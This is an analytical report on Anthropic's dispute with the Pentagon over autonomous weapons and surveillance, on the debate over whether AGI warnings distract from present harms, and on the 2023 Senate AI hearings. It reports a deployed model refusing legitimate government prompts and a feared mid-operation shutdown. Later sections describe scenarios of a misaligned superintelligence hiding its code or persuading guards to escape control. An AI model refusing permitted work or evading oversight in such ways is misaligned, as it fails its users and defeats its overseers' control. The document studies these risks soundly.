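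After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Why Anthropic refused the two uses

According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said it refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough, and for domestic surveillance because such surveillance violates fundamental rights.

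The first objection is technical, and it would no longer apply if a later version of Claude passed demanding enough tests. In his statement of February 26, Amodei conceded that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make AI reliable enough for them.

Better models make the surveillance objection stronger. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never read all these records, but a capable model could turn them into profiles of nearly everyone. A promise to use Claude only lawfully therefore did not reassure Anthropic, which argued that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a court order to buy such records, but the Senate never passed it.

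In his emails, Amodei also used unreliability as an argument against surveillance, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In a long essay in January 2026, he had placed both surveillance and autonomous weapons under one political fear, "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He warned there that an autonomous weapon might work well for the wrong ruler, whereas in the negotiations he argued that it might not work. The second argument probably had a better chance, because a supplier can speak with authority about the defects of its own product but has much less standing to tell an army that it cannot be trusted with a product that works.

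A weapons risk and a privacy risk therefore ended up in the same contract clause. UN diplomats would send the two problems to different bodies, but here a single product from one supplier could create both.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was also narrow. It would not have ruled out a system like Lavender, which recommends targets, as long as an officer approved each strike. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said people made the final decisions.

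### The Pentagon's fear of a model that refuses

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say over how the military used its product. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer argued that a company is free to criticize the government or turn down its business, but that commanders cannot plan around a vital tool if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

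Anthropic feared that a weapon would kill the wrong people because nobody had checked its choice of target, while the Pentagon feared that an operation would fail because the software would not do what the commander needed. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also said that in December 2025 the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, an officer under attack could have to wait for a company executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

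The feared shutdown of Claude in the middle of a battle could come from the model's training, but not from a clause in the contract. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once Claude runs on Pentagon systems, the company cannot access, alter or switch off the model, or see what users type.

However, training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, but testers might not anticipate an unusual request from an officer in an emergency. This risk is real, but it would have remained even if Anthropic had signed an "all lawful uses" clause. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they argued that the company might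 secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

"All lawful uses" permits a great deal, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person does not have to approve every target.

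If engineers wanted a model like Claude to assign targets to a group of armed drones and order the strikes, they would need approval before development from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael held. They would then have to test the system under realistic conditions and show that it would either stay within the area and period its commander intended or break off and ask for instructions. Senior officials would have to review it again before the military could field it.

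The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, and some defensive weapons are exempt, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive does not ban any category of weapon outright. The military could use the drones if they passed, whereas Anthropic's clause would have kept Claude out of them whatever the test results.

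A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers have mostly required the Pentagon to keep them informed. The defense act for 2024 requires it to notify them of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and on March 9 the company sued in two courts. One designation, which Anthropic challenged before Lin in San Francisco, relied on Section 3252, a power Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of national security systems. The other relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company that receives notice of an exclusion under that act can seek review in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges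 the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

In the early rulings, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, but the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation. The appeals judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, and weighed this against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

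The final rulings came on August 27 and September 25.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sabotage by "an adversary" | The 2018 act, on sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Evidence of a security risk | No articulable basis for expecting sabotage | "Ample support" |
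| Chance to respond | Anthropic got none beforehand, in violation of the Constitution | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance |
| Result | Against the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. A domestic company that negotiated openly and calmly is hard to classify as an adversary. The 2018 act applies to "any person", which is a much easier test to meet, although it still requires a risk of sabotage or manipulation.

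The judges also interpreted the same events differently. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that Anthropic took no action and that Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court treated the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation. That court also gave weight to Claude's past refusals of government users' requests. In the majority opinion, quoted by Reuters, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

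Lin is more convincing on the motive. If Michael really believed on March 2 that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, it is odd that he was close to a deal with it on March 4. In April, news outlets also reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. The majority has a better case on unpredictability, since nobody can fully foresee what a large model will do, but this is true of every supplier's model. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, so opacity alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

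Neither court decided whether the military may let AI choose whom to kill, how reliable such AI would have to be, or whether mass surveillance with purchased data is legal. The appeals majority left it to the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to pick another supplier, so Anthropic could have won both cases without getting its two limits back.

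### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling over whether Anthropic fits the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she argued it does, but that was the majority's position, so its summary is almost certainly missing a "not".

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority's reading "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They returned to the uses Anthropic had refused, writing that the Pentagon had never explained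 why it should have mass domestic surveillance at all, or reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with its commitment to follow international law (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with Lin's decision gives the court another reason to take this one.

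### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's contract nevertheless permits all lawful purposes. According to the excerpts the company published, the Pentagon may not use its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main such policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each target, so this term adds little to the limits the Pentagon had already set for itself. After criticism, OpenAI added a more explicit term against intentional domestic surveillance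 of Americans.

OpenAI relied more on technical limits. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safety filters and cleared employees involved. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. The cloud restriction has some value because a drone cannot rely on a distant data center when an enemy is jamming its radio. It does much less to stop a model from choosing targets at headquarters, where the connection is good.

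### Can a contract replace a public rule?

Anthropic's clause applied only to one customer's use of Anthropic's product, and the company could not check whether the customer complied. Lin described it as a "purely contractual limit". If an agency had secretly used Claude to profile millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak or not at all. The people the clause protected were not parties to the contract, so they would have had trouble suing over a breach.

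Companies can also change their minds. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Another objection is democratic, since voters did not choose Amodei and a supplier with a veto could block uses of force that they support as well as ones they oppose.

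These are good reasons to prefer a public rule, but they only apply if someone writes one. The UN talks have not produced a binding limit in more than a decade, and the Pentagon can revise its directive at any time. Amodei argued that Anthropic knew its models' failures better than its customer did, and a developer will often learn of such problems before any legislature does. The clause also worked reasonably well for a while. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in place, and Lin found no sign that it considered them a security risk before the dispute.

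A contract can therefore serve as a stopgap only while the customer accepts it. This one failed once the Pentagon objected, and the appeals ruling makes other suppliers less likely to insist on such limits because they now risk exclusion.

Some lawmakers have tried to write limits into law. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several House members proposed to bar federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

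Outsiders could not easily check whether the military was following a statute on classified networks, and a quick click might count as human authorization. But a statute would change what "lawful" means, so the clause that Hegseth demanded from every supplier would impose both of Anthropic's limits in all their contracts, even for companies that had never asked for those limits.

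## Public warnings about AGI, and whether they distract from present harms

Senator Slotkin's bill and Anthropic's contract terms concern AI that the Pentagon can already buy, but Amodei has also warned about AI that nobody has built. In May 2023 he joined hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was one of a series of public warnings that began with autonomous weapons in 2015 and had extended to superintelligence by 2025. Critics say the later warnings distract governments from the harm AI already does.

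### Four statements and an encyclical

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized three of the four statements below. The Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published the one on extinction.

| Statement | What the signatories feared | What they asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | An arms race that puts cheap killing machines in the hands of terrorists and dictators | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | 34,378 people, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
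| Pause, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk |
| Extinction, May 2023 | Human extinction | "Global priority" for the risk, with no specific measure | Hundreds, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI |
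| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Loss of control, livelihoods and liberties, and possibly extinction | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice |

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) is mostly about how cheap autonomous weapons could become. Its signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", since they need no rare materials and any major military power could mass-produce them. The letter does not count cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons, because people choose their targets. The signatories also had a professional motive. They wrote that most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons and did not want others to provoke a public backlash against the field. An early count reproduced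 by Stop Killer Robots (2015) put 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among the first 20,171 signatories. The letter does not discuss AGI, although Hawking and Musk had already warned about it elsewhere.

The institute's best-known letter reversed this in 2023. The pause letter appeared on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and asked four questions. *Using AI to cheat* (Coyne, 2023) reproduces them. They cover machines that "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", the automation of jobs, minds that might "obsolete and replace us", and "loss of control of our civilization". The questions put a problem already familiar from the news within a few lines of the most speculative fear about AGI, and they don't mention autonomous weapons.

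The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists Bengio, a Turing Award winner, first among its prominent signatories. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, said in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that the signatories did not want to halt all AI development. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before publication, and that the real signatories did not all agree with the institute. No leading lab paused, and Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company less than four months after the letter.

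The extinction statement avoided such disagreements by saying very little. In Entman's terms, it defines a problem and judges its importance but gives no cause or remedy. Supporters of a complete ban could therefore sign it, as could executives who planned to train larger models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but none of them signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, which both called for a halt to some of their own work. Hassabis's signature on the weapons letter fits the same pattern, because that ban would have restricted armies rather than his own work. The executives' signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for any particular law. They may still have been sincere, since an executive who fears AGI may believe that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful.

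The Future of Life Institute has more recently returned to a mixed list of risks. Its summary of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 begins with the replacement of people in ever more roles and the concentration of power in unaccountable institutions.

Pope Leo XIV also combines the subjects. He chose his name partly in honor of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, and its themes include war, work and truth. Catholic social teaching starts from human dignity, which is also the basis of the campaign against killer robots. With dignity as the starting point, there is less need to choose between present and future harms, since a weapon that selects its victims, a lost livelihood and a faked video can all violate it. Dignity is less useful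 for deciding how much money or time each problem should get.

### A skeptic's case against regulating both

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) discusses autonomous weapons and AGI together in order to argue against a global regulator for either. Adam Thierer, then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants to reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's continued existence. Critics of technology have applied it to social media, and Thierer warns that such "threat inflation" will make people ignore the dangers that do deserve the word.

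Thierer treats AI weapons as a more serious and more manageable problem than AGI. He concedes that killer robots pose a risk that is "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that some precautionary rules may be necessary. Drones and armed robots are physical objects, which officials can track much as they track firearms. Slowing AGI, by contrast, means limiting "compute", the computing power that developers use to train large models. Thierer considers this close to hopeless because the core of the technology is code that anyone can copy, and because governments were spending heavily on more computing power in 2023.

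The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the most dangerous technologies might require worldwide surveillance of research. Thierer replies that a global body is unlikely to persuade every country to accept this, that good and bad uses of robotics rely on largely the same science, and that such surveillance could create its own disaster, a highly repressive government. Treaties are hardly more reliable, as the Soviet Union showed when it signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge program to make them. Thierer prefers constant communication among governments, professional norms and voluntary standards, while the United States keeps up with its adversaries' capabilities.

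This case is weakest where it contrasts trackable weapons with untrackable AGI. Shop-bought drones and copied software make crude autonomous weapons hard to track. The largest AI models need thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make, and buildings that use as much electricity as a town. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. This control may not last, because some chips are smuggled and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. But for now, an inspector could probably find a new frontier model more easily than a workshop full of armed drones. The stronger point, about biological weapons, applies to any AI treaty that relies on trust, and many signatories of the pause letter would agree with it.

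### The charge of distraction

Thierer thought that exaggerated warnings could divert attention and money, and other critics have made this their main complaint. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors wrote that the prospect of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They also thought that doomsday talk encourages an AI race between nations, making conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely. Thierer had grouped such weapons with AGI, but the editors counted them among the real dangers that talk of AGI distracts from.

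In Scientific American, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticized the research behind the warnings. They argued that too much of it comes from companies or company-funded academics, and that much of it is "junk science" that nobody can reproduce. One of their examples was a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is harder to dismiss this way because METR is an outside team, though it depended on Anthropic for access to records and staff.

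Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave two reasons in Undark, an online science magazine, why the industry might like the extinction statement. Fixing biased or error-prone products costs money now, while action against extinction might consist of "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Telling people that a product could end the world also advertises the product. But Calo thought most of the signatories were genuinely worried.

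*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs the charge as a formal argument, given here in slightly simpler words:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It lets technology executives dominate policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation.
   - It lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
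   - It leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the warnings has to reject one of its premises. Swoboda and colleagues doubt all of them. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, so their evidence deserves a close look.

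**Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to the success of ChatGPT, which would also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. For 2023, this is a likelier explanation than the critics' claim that warnings about AGI drove investment. The critics have a better case over a longer period, because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest competitors in the race, started their companies partly out of fear of what careless developers would do with AGI.

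AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and oil executives, who played the risks down. AI executives' money and position explain their access better than their statements about extinction do. They have not consistently asked for self-regulation. Altman proposed a federal license for powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, but Calo notes that he also threatened to leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome. An executive can support regulation in general and still resist a particular law.

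Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive publicly called its image generator's biased output "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. This is weak evidence against the claim that companies use AGI warnings to distract from present harms, because a company facing a scandal has little choice but to address it. Meta is a better counterexample. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserve full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download at the time, and rules on catastrophic risk might have restricted those releases. A company can therefore benefit as much from arguing that AGI warnings are a distraction as from issuing them.

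In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, although he signed a milder law on that subject a year later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs along with dangerous models. These measures show that politicians did not forget present harms, but they can't show whether politicians would have done more about those harms without the warnings about AGI.

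The second premise assumes that attention to one risk takes attention away from the other. Swoboda and colleagues reply that concern about extinction can also draw attention to other risks, and that rules for present systems may make later ones safer. They admit some trade-offs. A regulator who makes developers remove biased text from their training data may help people who face discrimination now without making a superintelligence any easier to control. Calo puts the premise more bluntly, writing that "money and attention are finite". That is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that extinction competes mainly with algorithmic bias, since time spent on extinction could equally have gone to unrelated issues such as farm subsidies.

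*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that people in wealthy countries choose which AI risk counts as the most important, and points to misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before today's chatbots existed. Even if warnings about AGI didn't reduce total attention to present harms, people setting the agenda in London and San Francisco might still overlook harms in countries like Kenya.

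### Weapons as a checkpoint

Some skeptics accept that superintelligence might be dangerous but argue that people will have many chances to stop it. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers made this case in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that it could not kill large numbers of people unless someone connected it to suitable weapons. They wrote that if governments were building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, we should do everything possible to stop them.

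On this view, a treaty on autonomous weapons would also protect people against AGI, without anyone having to settle whether AGI is near. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, since a system that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion might earn money, hire help or talk its way past a guard. They put more trust in decisions that people make before such a system exists, and describe the proposed six-month pause as one. The weapons checkpoint would still have some value, because a guard who might be persuaded is better than no guard, and the system may turn out to be less persuasive than described.

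### Price's reply to Nature

Huw Price, a philosopher and co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the *Nature* editors broke an elementary rule of safety. The rule is that the worse a possible accident would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) illustrates this with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the booster rockets. NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers' estimates were nearer 1 in 100.

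Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough safety standard for AI. Airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and a technology that could kill eight billion people should be at least that safe. Those who warn of disaster therefore need to show only that it is a realistic possibility, while those who would set the warning aside need to be almost certain that it won't happen. Price argues that *Nature* had assembled nowhere near the expertise needed for that certainty, given that Russell and other leaders of the field were among the worried.

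A critic could object that this rule would forbid everything, because anyone can invent a tiny chance of an infinite disaster. Price answers that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than any present harm from AI. At a chance of 1 in 10 million, there would be 800 expected deaths, and a regulator might reasonably work on fraud or unsafe medical software first. Price leaves open whether the aviation standard should apply to each new model, each year or the whole future of AI, and these choices would lead to very different rules.

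The reply successfully rebuts the editors' advice to stop talking about the subject, but it does not refute the claim about distraction, which could be true even if the risk is real. Price recommends working on both kinds of risk together, partly because early decisions about a technology limit later ones.

### Three experiments on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

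Each participant read either nothing or five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, the headlines concerned existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

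The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. Without that correction, some of the hypotheses would probably have looked true by chance.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
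| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Readers of the existential headlines became more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If anything, they also became more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if they took extinction literally.

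The best evidence for distraction is the figure of −0.42 from the May experiment, which means that people who had just read about extinction thought bias and lost jobs mattered less. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, too close to the usual limit of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that ground alone. A better reason for doubt is that the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The published numbers imply that the true effect in June was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a small distraction effect is possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely. Half the participants in May were British and all those in June were American, so a difference between countries could explain the different results.

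Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the experiments as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments show that a few headlines don't stop people from thinking about present harms, but not what years of such headlines would do or what happens inside a government.

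### Official attention, money and lobbying

Hoes and Gilardi measured only public opinion, so their experiments do not show how the warnings affect official agendas, funding and regulation. A participant can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for one more hearing has to choose between them, as does an agency with only a few staff who understand large models. Officials could therefore neglect deepfakes even if voters continued to worry about them.

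The warnings brought their signatories closer to officials. Several testified to the Senate within months, and governments signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Funding also helped. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on catastrophic risks, was funding the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Whatever the public thinks, an adviser worried about engineered viruses may draft a different bill from one worried about tenants rejected by an algorithm.

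Other evidence suggests that the warnings did not distract from present harms. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its largest previous grant to the group. In November, ten foundations promised over $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. A House of Lords committee also agreed with the critics, concluding in 2024 that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

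This evidence doesn't show whether the letters distracted from present harms, because nobody knows what the same foundations and committees would have done without them. A better test would compare committees or agencies that heard from the signatories with similar ones that did not, and count what each did afterward about bias, privacy and fraud. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the committees that invited the signatories were probably more interested in AI from the start.

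Campaigners have their own reason to talk about present harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test of different messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners against superintelligence who want broad public support will therefore tend to talk about jobs and children as well. This mix of concerns looks confused to someone drafting a law, but it makes sense as a way to build a coalition.

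### Which arguments divide the commentators

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tests whether people on each side mainly hold different values, in which case more evidence about AI would do little to bring them together. The study covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to break guests' statements about AI into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values, and filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

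The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They asked whether one person could hold both and, if not, where the reasoning behind them first diverged.

| Topic | Optimistic, pessimistic and neutral conclusions | Pairs that contradict each other | Main sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87, 106, 16 | 7,526 of 9,182 (82%) | Cause and effect (40%), forecasts (26%) |
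| Jobs | 66, 36, 18 | 869 of 2,358 (37%) | Forecasts (48%), cause and effect (38%) |
| Human relationships | 36, 29, 33 | 265 of 1,030 (26%) | Cause and effect (42%), then values |

Values account for only 11% of the basic disagreements about existential risk. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun considers the danger manageable. He argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually, that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that everyone will have an AI assistant to block manipulation much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects new methods to spread too quickly for one actor to keep a decisive lead.

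Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of a superintelligence would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single error for a century or more, which no complex program has ever done. A system that rewrites itself could also hide parts of its code elsewhere, and a single failure might leave no chance to recover. He and LeCun disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious mistake. The history of countermeasures that LeCun cites is reassuring only if such a recovery is possible.

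The most common pessimistic argument among the guests, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, a forecast that has become harder to defend since many of them spoke. Another optimistic argument is that designed machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Faster progress does not refute this argument, because a system could be very capable and still lack those drives.

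The debate about jobs is also about the future, above all whether AI will create new work as earlier machines did. Values matter more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman could agree that a companion bot makes people feel less lonely and still disagree about whether people ought to have that kind of company. However, the sample on this topic is small, and the greater role of values was not statistically significant.

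One podcast is a narrow sample of public debate. Its guests talk mostly about science and technology, which probably reduces the share of arguments about justice or power. The method also compares only what speakers say about the same topic, so it misses disagreements about which topic deserves attention, like the one between *Nature* and Price. That disagreement may still depend heavily on forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2028 would divide a regulator's budget very differently from someone who expects it in 2100, even if they cared equally about extinction and deepfakes.

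## The US Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, and what Congress did next

US senators had to divide their attention in this way at six hearings called "Oversight of AI", which the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held between May 2023 and September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Both were former state attorneys general with experience pursuing companies that harm consumers, and both thought Congress had waited too long to regulate social media.

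### From lost jobs to extinction

Blumenthal opened the series on May 16, 2023, with a recording of software imitating his voice to read a statement written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms AI was already causing, including disinformation, housing discrimination and deepfakes, and called mass unemployment perhaps "the biggest nightmare", according to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

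His concern about jobs affected how he understood a warning about extinction. He quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered the question about jobs, predicting that AI would eliminate some and create better ones. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not explain how.

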